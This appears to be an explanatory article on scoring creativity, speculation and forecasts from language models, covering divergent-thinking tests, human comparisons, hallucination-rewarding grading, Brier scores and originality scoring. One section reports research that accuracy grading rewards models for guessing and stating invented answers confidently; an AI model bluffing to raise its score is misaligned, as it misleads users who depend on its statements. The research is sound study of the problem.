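# Measuring divergent thinking in language models: scoring ideas and scenarios separately from factual accuracy

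## Divergent thinking and the tests that measure it

Divergent thinking is the ability to produce many varied and unusual answers to a question that has no single right one. Psychologists have tested it in people since the 1950s, mostly as a sign of creative potential. Since 2022, researchers have given the same tests to language models.

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford contrasted divergent thinking with convergent thinking, which means finding the one answer that fits all the given conditions. Convergent tasks are easy to mark. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, used one called the Remote Associates Test, which gives the test-taker three words, such as "dream", "break" and "light", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. The only correct answer here is "day". A divergent task might ask what a brick is good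 for, apart from building. Hundreds of answers would be acceptable and no answer key exists, so the marker first has to decide what to count.

Guilford thought creative work needed both divergent and convergent thinking. In his model, as Koivisto and Grassini (2023) summarise it in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, spontaneous, divergent thinking supplies the novel ideas, and a more controlled, convergent process checks them against what the task requires.

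### Four scores for one list

Psychologists score a list of answers in up to four ways. Suppose someone writes down five uses for a brick:

1. paperweight
2. doorstop
3. bookend
4. grind it into red pigment for paint
5. heat it by the fire, wrap it in a towel and warm a bed

Fluency is the number of ideas, here five. Flexibility is the number of different categories among them. The paperweight, the doorstop and the bookend all hold something in place, so they share a category. Colouring and heating are the other two, which makes three in total. Some researchers report this total, but Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, divided it by the number of ideas, which gives 3/5, or 0.6.

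Elaboration is the amount of detail in the test-taker's description of an idea. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) measured it as words per answer in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*. The five answers above have 1, 1, 1, 7 and 14 words, an average of 4.8. Originality is how uncommon an idea is and how far it is from the obvious. Scorers judge it by its rarity among other people's answers, by human ratings or by a computed distance in meaning. If 40 people in 100 write "paperweight" and only one suggests warming a bed, the bed-warming answer scores higher for rarity.

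These scores can change independently. Adding "hold down a tarpaulin" to the list raises fluency to six but leaves the category count at three, so the ratio drops to 0.5. Replacing "paperweight" with "a paperweight to stop letters blowing off a desk in summer" raises elaboration without changing the idea.

### What the test-taker does

The Alternative Uses Test grew out of a 1954 test called Unusual Uses. Each item in the published edition, Mind Garden's *Alternate Uses*, names a familiar object, such as a newspaper, and its ordinary use. The test-taker then has a limited time to list up to six other uses. Researchers usually drop the limit of six and allow two or three minutes per object. Their instructions also often encourage unusual ideas. For example, Hubert and colleagues told participants that ideas could be "silly or strange" as long as they were creative.

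Guilford's Consequences test is the classic test closest to imagining futures. The published version, Mind Garden's *Consequences (Guilford's Consequences)*, has five questions that begin "What would be the result if ...?" and takes about ten minutes. The scorer counts obvious and remote answers separately. A remote answer is a distant association that is likely to force a change in other ideas. For example, Hubert and colleagues used the prompt that humans no longer needed sleep. "People would have more free time" is an obvious answer, while "Courts would have to rethink how long a year in prison is" is remote because it changes an idea unrelated to sleep. The test-taker does not have to estimate how likely any consequence is or explain how one leads to another, so even a good list of consequences falls short of a scenario.

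Ellis Paul Torrance developed the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a longer battery with a verbal and a drawing form, from Guilford's work. *The originality of machines* (Guzik, Byrge and Gilde, 2023) describes the six verbal activities, using made-up examples because the real items are confidential. In three of them, the test-taker sees a picture, such as a dog looking at a front door, and either asks questions about it, guesses what caused the scene or guesses what will follow. In the fourth, the test-taker improves a product such as a toy train. The fifth, "Unusual Uses", is an Alternative Uses item. The last, "Just Suppose", resembles Guilford's Consequences, with questions such as what would happen if all children became giants for one day a week. One sample answer is that bigger soccer balls could do new damage to homes.

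Torrance's publisher, Scholastic Testing Service, marks the booklets, counts only answers that are relevant to the task and converts the totals into national percentiles. The original tests had all four scores, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CreativityPrism* that the current verbal form no longer includes elaboration.

The Divergent Association Task is a newer and much shorter test. The test-taker names ten nouns as different in meaning as possible, and a program computes how far apart their meanings are.

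### Novelty and appropriateness

Psychologists commonly define creativity as novelty together with appropriateness, meaning that an idea must be new, fit the task and be able to work. Wordings vary ("original and useful", "original and effective"), but they all require appropriateness, because without it noise would count as creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which people answered a noun with a verb. Random verbs scored highest on novelty and lowest on appropriateness, common verbs did the reverse, and creative answers fell in between.

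The classic tests mostly measure novelty rather than usefulness. Koivisto and Grassini told their raters to put novelty above usefulness, but to give confusing or illogical answers the lowest mark. Haase and Hanel (2023), in *Artificial muses*, left usefulness out, arguing that nobody can judge it well without a real application. The tests also leave out convergent thinking, which *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) gives as one reason why they do not capture creative thinking as a whole. A high score on the Alternative Uses Test is therefore stronger evidence of divergent thinking than of creativity.

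### How a language model takes the test

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. In a step called sampling, a program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. If a token has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at temperature 1, about 7.4 times at 0.5 and about 1.6 times at 2. At temperature 0, the program takes the highest-scoring token.

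A higher temperature produces rarer words, but not reliably more divergent ones. Nakajima and colleagues tried several settings on the Divergent Association Task and found that scores rose with temperature in some model families and fell in others. Stevenson and colleagues found no relation between temperature and flexibility in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, but they varied the setting only between 0.65 and 0.80, a range too narrow to show much.

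Sampling also lets one model stand in for a group of participants. Researchers open a fresh session for each "participant" and get a somewhat different list each time. Because every session draws from the same model, the sessions are not equivalent to separate people. Koivisto and Grassini stopped at eleven sessions per chatbot because the answers had begun to repeat.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, so that similar meanings lie close together. Semantic distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For the Alternative Uses Test, researchers measure the distance between the object's name and the answer, on the theory that a more original use lies further from the object.

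Instruction tuning is extra training on requests paired with good responses. Before this training, a language model only continues text, and might follow a test question with more test questions. Afterward it answers the question, so chatbots can take these tests with much the same instructions as people.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) asked to grade the output of a model or a person. It is cheap and fast, but researchers have to check it against people. Haase and Hanel used a grader already trained on human scores for the Alternative Uses Test, and its scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.94 with the average of six human raters. Hou and colleagues collected human judgments for every measure that relied on an LLM judge.

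### The first comparisons with people

In 2022, Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Alternative Uses Test and compared its ideas with those of 42 Amsterdam students. The students' ideas were more original, while GPT-3's were more useful. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and within about fourteen months four more teams had published comparisons, which disagree about originality.

| Study | People | Machine | Number of ideas from the machine | Who or what scored originality | Result |
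|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues | 42 students, 2 minutes per object | GPT-3, 144 runs | 9 or 10 requested | two human judges | people higher |
| Haase and Hanel | 100 paid online participants, 3 minutes | five chatbots, GPT-4 added later | two to three times as many as people | six human raters and a trained grader | no average difference for the first five |
| Koivisto and Grassini | 256 paid online participants, 30 seconds | three chatbots, 11 sessions each | similar to people's | six human raters and semantic distance | chatbots higher on average, best people usually on top |
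| Guzik and colleagues | 24 students, plus national norms | GPT-4, 8 submissions | up to the test's maximum | the publisher's scorers | GPT-4 in the top 1% |
| Hubert and colleagues | 151 paid online participants, 3 minutes | GPT-4, 151 sessions | same as a paired person | semantic distance | GPT-4 higher |

The shift is partly due to improvements in the models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, beat nearly all of the older chatbots in Haase and Hanel's follow-up. It is the newest model in the table, so none of these results describes current systems.

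Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the human baseline. Haase and Hanel's best-known figure, that 9.4% of people were more original than GPT-4, is an average over five objects, and the results varied widely: 29% of people beat it on "ball" and none did on "tire". Koivisto and Grassini found that a person gave the top-scoring answer in most cases, but they compared 256 people with 33 chatbot sessions, which gave people many more chances at a high score. The result also depends on which people are compared. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, divided 81 students into a more and a less creative group, and ChatGPT-4o fell between the two.

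The scorers also disagreed. On "fork", Haase and Hanel's human raters gave people 2.37 out of 5 and the five chatbots 1.78. The trained grader scored the chatbots higher, 3.01 to 2.78, but that gap was not statistically significant. Only the trained grader scored GPT-4, because Haase and Hanel expected human raters to recognise its answers. To avoid the same problem, Guzik and colleagues had assistants copy GPT-4's answers out by hand before the publisher's scorers saw them.

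The number of ideas also affects scores. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, each additional idea lowered a list's average rating by about 0.09 points and raised its best rating by about 0.14, so whether a long list helps depends on which of the two a researcher reports. Haase and Hanel prompted the chatbots with "What else?" up to three times and conceded that their fluency figures meant little as a result. Guzik and colleagues gave the students a time limit but limited GPT-4 only by the maximum number of answers, which gave it more chances to earn points. The number of answers cannot fully explain GPT-4's advantage, however, since the scorers counted 95% of its "Just Suppose" answers as original and only 24% of the students'.

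In January 2024, Carolus and colleagues repeated Koivisto and Grassini's experiment with 50 people. They gave another 50 people two minutes per object instead of 30 seconds and asked them for quantity as well as quality. The chatbots kept their higher average under both sets of conditions, but their lead on the best answer disappeared in the longer version. Because the team changed the time and the instructions together, it is unclear which change removed that lead.

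Later researchers have tended to match the number of ideas. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) pairs each of 481 human lists with a GPT-5-mini list containing the same number of uses. Hubert and colleagues had already matched the number of ideas in 2024, but not their length. GPT-4's answers averaged 15 words on the Alternative Uses Test, compared with 3 for people, and 39 words on the Consequences prompts, compared with 5 for people.

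## What accuracy scores leave out when a model speculates or plans

The Alternative Uses Test has no answer key, but most benchmarks for language models do. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, and a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Scoring this way requires questions that mean the same to everyone, a key with the right answers, and one grade per answer. A question like "What could go wrong with this plan?" meets none of these conditions.

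Suppose a town plans to close its only bridge for eight months of repairs and run a ferry in the meantime, and a council officer asks a model what could go wrong. The answer depends on whose problems count and how far ahead the officer is looking, and nobody can write a complete answer key. Experts could list the twenty failures they think most likely, but a grader who marked against that list would give no credit for a real hazard the experts had missed, which is the most useful thing the model could offer. A single grade is also a poor fit, because the answer may contain a dozen statements, some of them checkable today and others guesses about next winter. RAND, an American research institute, notes that evaluators of open-ended tasks often have to rely on crude automatic metrics or expensive human graders.

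### How accuracy grading rewards guessing

Accuracy grading also shapes how models behave, because developers choose and tune models by their scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the persistence of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, to this kind of grading. Usually, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the team examined worked this way. In the tenth, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score below a passable answer with invented details.

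One way to discourage guessing is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. A model that is 70% sure would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

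The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline when its two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so an accuracy leaderboard would rank the more careful version lower. With one point off for each wrong answer, however, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The share of questions answered wrongly therefore fell from about 44% to about 14%.

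The penalty suits factual questions but fits speculation poorly. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues count an open-ended answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they concede that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose each item on a list of possible failures independently has a 95% chance of containing no false statement. A list of five then passes 77% of the time and a list of twenty only 36%, so a model scores better by listing fewer failures. "I don't know" is the right reply to a question about a stranger's birthday, but it doesn't help the council officer, who is asking because nobody knows the answer.

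### What a factual test measures

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from declined ones. Besides accuracy, the firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, describes as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 30/40, or 75%.

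The rate means little without the accuracy figure. Kili Technology gives the example of Cohere's Command A+, which had a rate of only 14% but an accuracy of 9%. That works out to about 13 wrong answers in every 100 questions and 78 that were partial or missing.

Leading models differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

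These figures show how often a model invents an answer when it lacks a fact. This matters to the council officer because advice about the bridge depends on facts such as how many people cross it. But factual tests don't include questions about hazards that nobody has listed. A model with a rate of 4% might suggest three obvious hazards, while a model with a rate of 59% might suggest thirty good ones mixed with invented traffic figures. A factual test would detect the invented figures but not the difference in the number and quality of the hazards.

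### Grading forecasts

Questions about the future can also have an answer key, if the grader waits for the outcome. A forecast assigns a probability to a stated outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the date a forecasting question is asked from its later resolution date, when the outcome becomes known.

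Plain accuracy is a poor way to score forecasts because it ignores confidence. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) give the example of two models that assign 55% and 95% to the same event. Both predict "yes", so accuracy treats them as equal. Forecasting researchers commonly use the Brier score instead, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A model that gives an 80% chance that a ferry will start on time scores 0.04 if the ferry does and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

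Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states a probability *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who claims certainty has an expected score of 0.30.

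A forecaster can get a low error score just by answering easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is unimpressive. Scores therefore need to be compared with a baseline. If 10% of the events in a set happen, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without reading the questions. Li and colleagues gave four Claude models, from versions 4.1 to 4.6, questions from the betting site Polymarket with no search tools or background. On events after the models' training data ended, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 for this kind of constant forecast.

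Systems that can look things up and combine several models do much better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. These are head-to-head scores, where 0 means a tie, so they are not comparable with Brier scores. Individually, four professionals still ranked above every bot.

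A second comparison points the same way but is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that the benchmark's forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, and that none of them demonstrably beat it. *Not So Fast* is a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In its client work, a small sample, the company has not found that language models equal superforecasters. It also notes that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. On such questions, the best AI systems now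 forecast about as well as professionals.

### Who thinks of the question

In all of these tests, someone other than the forecaster supplied the questions. The institute fills templates with data such as economic time series and takes its other questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) drew the 1,367 events in its benchmark, Prophet Arena, from such markets, selecting them partly by popularity. An event nobody has thought of has no market, so no forecaster can gain or lose points on it. The models in Prophet Arena also wrote a short rationale for each forecast, which might have included an unexpected consideration, but the team scored only the probabilities.

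Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) call this skill strategic foresight, which they define in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* as the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they unfold. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked models which of two would raise more. Comparing every pair in both orders gave 870 comparisons. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. For the human participants, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

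This is good evidence that models from 2025 could predict better than those people, although it covers only 30 projects on one site. It is not evidence about speculation, because nobody had to say how a project might fail or what could disrupt the whole market for it.

Thinking of questions helps forecasters indirectly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system, the top one on ForecastBench, generates sub-questions before it gives a probability. Csaszar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which MBA students who considered more distinct factors were better at predicting Kickstarter results. But an idea improves a forecasting score only if it moves the probability in the right direction. An idea that leaves the chance of a late ferry at 30% doesn't improve the score, even if it would persuade the town to hire a second boat.

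Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why this omission matters for risk. They write about catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems, but their argument is general. Analysts have to list possible harms before they can assign probabilities to them. Assessors of a new drug mostly know which harms to list, such as liver damage, and need only estimate how often the drug causes them. For a new technology, the list itself is uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. They warn that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past ones.

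An incomplete list of hazards can make an estimate of expected loss too low. Suppose the town knows of two hazards, one with a 2% chance of costing £10 million and the other with a 1% chance of costing £30 million. The expected loss is £200,000 plus £300,000, or £500,000. If the council has overlooked a third hazard with a 1% chance of costing £100 million, the true expected loss is £1.5 million. The council's estimate is too low by a factor of three, although both of its probabilities are right.

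Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, and the two groups repeat the cycle. They model this on a US government programme that covers terrorism risk. In 2024 the programme required insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack had happened, so someone had to invent the details, including the wind direction, before insurers could estimate the losses.

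In the paper's mathematical model, this process gives more complete risk estimates than relying on past events alone. The result depends on assumptions about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios, and the paper does not test the process with real analysts or language models. Even without the model, someone has to describe an event before anyone can estimate its probability.

### Three kinds of statement

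A speculative answer usually mixes statements that need different kinds of checking. Graders can split it into present-day facts, conditional inferences and conjectures.

| Kind of statement | Example from an answer about the bridge | How to check it | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day fact | The ferry company owns one boat. | Look it up | Factual accuracy, with a penalty for wrong answers |
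| Conditional inference | If that boat breaks down, ambulances face a 40-minute detour. | Work through the step from condition to conclusion | Soundness of the step, as judged by calculation or by an expert |
| Conjecture | Shops on the far bank may close for good. | Nobody can yet | Originality, breadth and appropriateness, with a probability added later |

The conditional inference can be correct even if the boat never breaks down, and a grader can check it now from the length of the road and the speed of an ambulance. No one can tell today whether the conjecture is true, but people can still judge whether it is obvious, whether it fits this town and how much it adds to the rest of the list. Tests of divergent thinking try to measure these qualities. For a longer account of the future, experts can also judge whether the chain of events is plausible.

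A single accuracy score can't show that one answer is more reliable while another has more ideas. Suppose answer A contains ten correct facts and one obvious conjecture, while answer B contains five factual claims, two of them false, and eight original hazards. A grader who counts conjectures as unsupported claims gives A 10/11, or 91%, and B 3/13, or 23%. A grader who ignores conjectures gives A 100% and B 60%. Both methods score A far higher, even though it offers only one obvious conjecture. Separate scores would show that A is reliable but nearly useless for planning, and that B is full of ideas but needs fact-checking. B would still lose points for its two false claims, and any hazard that depended on one of them would have to be rejected too.

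A statement's wording does not always show whether it is a factual claim or a conjecture. "The company may own only one boat" is a factual claim despite the "may", because anyone can look up the answer. "The shops will close" is a conjecture stated too confidently. Graders should therefore classify a statement by its subject and treat the wording as a sign of confidence. Otherwise a model could avoid factual grading by adding "may" to everything. Kalai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related gap in their own scheme, which sorts replies into correct, incorrect and declined and has no category for "I would guess".

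### Could a forecasting score do the whole job?

Graders can use the Brier score for some speculation once the outcomes are known, but not for all of it. If the council keeps the model's list of possible failures, it can check after eight months which failures occurred and whether the list included them. Where a conjecture can become a dated question with a clear outcome, someone should turn it into one.

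Many useful conjectures never get a fair test because people act on them. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a town's ferry service will collapse, and an officer responds by hiring a second boat. If the service then runs smoothly, the model gets a Brier score of 0.09, while a model that said 0% gets a perfect 0. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the problems for AI forecasting, and a warning that prevents the harm is the reverse case. Adding a condition ("if the town runs only one boat") removes the unfairness, but the forecast can't be scored once the town hires a second boat.

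Rare events pose a different problem because good and bad forecasts both look right nearly every time. Suppose some hazards each have a true chance of 2%, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.1%. It would take almost 900 independent hazards of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead reached twice its standard error, which is more than the number of bridges any town closes.

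A more theoretical objection is that a good set of scenarios is only a good probability distribution in another form. A complete distribution over everything that might happen would include every scenario with its correct probability, and anyone who wanted examples could sample from it.

Real forecasters assign probabilities only to outcomes they can describe and put the remainder under "other". Suppose two models each give a 30% chance that bridge repairs will overrun, but only one points out that protected birds nest under the bridge in spring and could halt the work. The council could act on that warning. If the repairs overrun, both models still get the same Brier score, 0.49.

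Random draws would also be a poor way to choose scenarios. A hundred draws have less than a one-in-ten chance of including an event with a probability of 0.1%, and planners often want to include such an event because of the damage it would do. The insurers' exercise used the scenario of a radioactive bomb in Atlanta because of its consequences, regardless of its likelihood.

The objection does show that a list alone can mislead, because a vivid scenario may seem likelier than it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriting step to temper excessive pessimism by limiting how much weight an implausible scenario gets, so they want the underwriters to work independently of the people who write the scenarios.

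## Scoring the originality of a single idea

Researchers developed ways to score the originality of single ideas mostly on the Alternative Uses Test, because its answers are short and thousands of people have answered the same questions.

### Splitting and cleaning the answers

Suppose a test-taker has to find uses for a shovel and types four lines: "dig a hole", "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase, or a sledge", "sledge" and "hdjk". Each idea gets its own score, so the researcher splits the second line into two ideas. The researcher then discards "dig a hole" because it is the shovel's ordinary use, the second "sledge" because it is a repeat, and "hdjk" because it means nothing. The two ideas left to score are flinging tennis balls for a dog and using the shovel as a sledge. This routine is standard. For example, in *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance*,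 a psychology experiment, the researchers discarded repetitive, incomplete and senseless answers before grading the rest.

Raters may disagree about whether an answer makes sense. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, pooled about 49,000 answers from eight German studies. They excluded an answer only if more than half of its raters had marked it as incomprehensible, and otherwise averaged the remaining ratings. One of their examples is "guiro", a musical instrument, which a rater who doesn't know the word may take for nonsense while the others grade it normally.

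Cleaning the data matters because nonsense is rare and unrelated to the object, so it can pass for originality. In *CAP*, Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025) were concerned about this problem in a program that grades drawings. They had trained it only on valid drawings, so they added 7,194 scribbles and other invalid drawings, each with a score of zero. The program's correlation with human ratings was then 0.94 on a test set that included invalid drawings, but only 0.80 on the valid ones, about the same as before. Most of the apparent gain came from recognizing invalid drawings, so a high correlation means little if the data still contain nonsense.

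### Rarity within a sample

The oldest idea is to count. If *N* people take the test and *m* of them give an idea, a low *m* makes the idea original. Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MuseScorer*, tried four formulas, which give quite different scores to the same idea:

| Formula | Given by 1 person in 200 | Given by 4 in 200 | Given by 60 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *m*/*N* | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
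| 1/*m* | 1 | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| 1 if *m* = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points up to 1% of the sample, 2 up to 3%, 1 up to 10%, 0 above that | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Before ideas can be counted, someone has to decide which wordings express the same idea. "Hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" clearly do, but many pairs are harder to judge. When two trained assistants grouped the same answers, one averaged about 400 groups per object and the other 231. Finer grouping produces smaller groups, which makes more ideas look rare. Participants' originality scores under the two groupings correlated at only 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the formula.

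MuseScorer automates the grouping. For each new idea, it uses embeddings to find the most similar existing groups, then asks a language model whether the idea rephrases one of them. If not, it starts a new group. Embeddings alone would not be enough, because "keep a door open" and "keep a door shut" have similar embeddings but are different uses. Participants' scores from MuseScorer correlated at 0.89 with their scores based on human grouping.

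Automated scores still depend on the sample. If 4 people in 200 suggest flinging balls for a dog, the idea earns 2 points under the last formula. In a sample of dog owners, 30 in 200 might suggest it, and the same words would earn nothing. Sample size also matters. In a sample of 40, an idea that only one person gives has a frequency of 2.5%, so no idea can earn 3 points. The cut-offs also vary between studies. *Creativity across the lifespan* awards 2 points to ideas given by up to 2% of people, 1 point up to 5% and none above that, so an idea given by 7% earns nothing there.

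When scoring a language model, one must also choose whether to compare its ideas with people's answers alone or with a pool that includes the model's own. Suppose 100 people and 100 sessions with one chatbot take the test, and an idea comes up in one person's list and in 60 of the sessions. Among the people, it occurs in 1% of lists and earns 3 points. In the combined pool, it occurs in about 31% and earns none. Comparing with people shows whether the idea would be new to a human reader, while using the combined pool also penalises the chatbot for repeating itself.

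### Trained human raters

Human raters give each idea a single score from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (highly creative). They consider how uncommon it is in the sample, how remote it is from what people usually think of, and how clever it is, meaning how smart, funny or insightful. A rater might give the dog answer a 3 because it is uncommon and rather funny but not very remote, since a shovel is already good for throwing soil.

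At least two raters work independently and then discuss any large differences. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, used scores that two students had given to 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork. The students had trained until they agreed with experienced raters. They scored all the answers mixed together, without knowing which came from people and which from ChatGPT-4o.

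Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent raters' marks for the same ideas match. Researchers usually report it as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between ideas rather than disagreement between raters. It matters whether the ICC is for one rater or for the average of several. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), three trained evaluators rated 1,103 ideas for business and environmental problems. The ICC was 0.45 for a single evaluator and 0.71 for the average of all three. This matches the standard formula for the average of *k* raters, *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the single-rater ICC, since 3 × 0.45/(1 + 2 × 0.45) = 0.71. By the same formula, the average of five such raters would have an ICC of about 0.80.

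Domanti's two raters had an ICC of 0.93, but they gave 94% of all answers a 2. On average, ChatGPT-4o scored 1.99, the more creative half of the students 2.11 and the less creative half 1.96. Scores this close together can rank groups when there are thousands of answers, but they give little information about which of two ordinary ideas is better. The scores are more informative at the top of the scale, where 13 of the 1,265 human answers (about 1%) scored 4 or more, compared with six of ChatGPT-4o's 3,548 (about 0.2%).

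Raters are also expensive and get tired, and laboratories instruct them differently. The German studies mostly had raters consider both novelty and effectiveness, whereas Domanti's raters had no separate criterion for whether a use would work.

### Semantic distance

A program can score the dog answer without raters. It converts "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" into embeddings and measures the angle between them, which is 68 degrees. The cosine of 68 degrees is 0.37, so the semantic distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. For comparison, Domanti and colleagues cite a distance of 0.46 between "coffee" and "drink" and 0.93 between "coffee" and "write".

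The method uses only the object and the answer, so the score doesn't depend on who else took the test. But it doesn't measure whether an idea works. "Write" is further from "coffee" than "drink" is, whether or not anyone could write with coffee. Because the score measures only distance, an ingenious use that involves something closely related to the object will score low.

When an answer has several words, averaging over all of them lets "for" and "a" influence the result. Older embeddings also gave each word the same numbers in every context, so "bank" was represented identically in "river bank" and "savings bank". *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes using only the word furthest from the object, a measure called maximum associative distance, and found that it came close to how human raters handled longer answers. However, one strange word can then raise the score of a dull idea.

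Patterson and colleagues put the correlation between semantic distance and human ratings at about 0.12 to 0.4 for single answers and about 0.45 to 0.85 for whole participants. A participant's score is usually the average of many answers, though the placebo experiment averaged only each person's best three. If the errors on 16 answers are independent, the error in their average is typically a quarter as large as the error on a single answer. Semantic distance can therefore be fairly good at identifying the more original people but poor at picking out the best idea. Averaging doesn't help if the errors all go in the same direction, for example because a scorer overrates one style of writing. Open Creativity Scoring's *Semantic Scoring*, a page by developers of a semantic-distance tool, now recommends a scorer trained on human ratings for most purposes.

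### Scorers trained on human ratings

That scorer is OCSAI (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence), which Haase and Hanel used as their trained grader. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on 27,217 answers with their human ratings. Given an object and an answer, it returns a score from 1 to 5. According to Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai*, the latest version is based on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini.

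CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) is a multilingual equivalent of OCSAI. Patterson and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a smaller language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on rated answers in 12 languages. They had 136,621 answers and used 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. CLAUS gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. On the test answers, its correlation with human ratings was between 0.65 (Russian) and 0.77 (German) in every language except Arabic and Hebrew, where it was lower. OCSAI's best reported correlation is 0.81. These correlations are for single answers, and both systems do far better than semantic distance.

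These tests used answers held back from the same collections that supplied the training data. When Saretzki and colleagues tried both scorers on their German answers, the correlations fell to 0.66 for OCSAI and 0.46 for CLAUS. Part of the drop may come from the differing instructions the German raters received. The original tests may also have been too easy, because Patterson and colleagues removed only exact duplicates before splitting their data. Answers with the same meaning could still appear in both sets, such as "hold papers down" in the training set and "paperweight" in the test set.

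OCSAI's correlations also varied by object, from 0.43 for car tyres to 0.91 for a brick in the individual German studies. It gave systematically lower scores to uses for bricks and knives, so its raw scores are not comparable across objects. It also gave 38% of the German answers a score of exactly 2.3.

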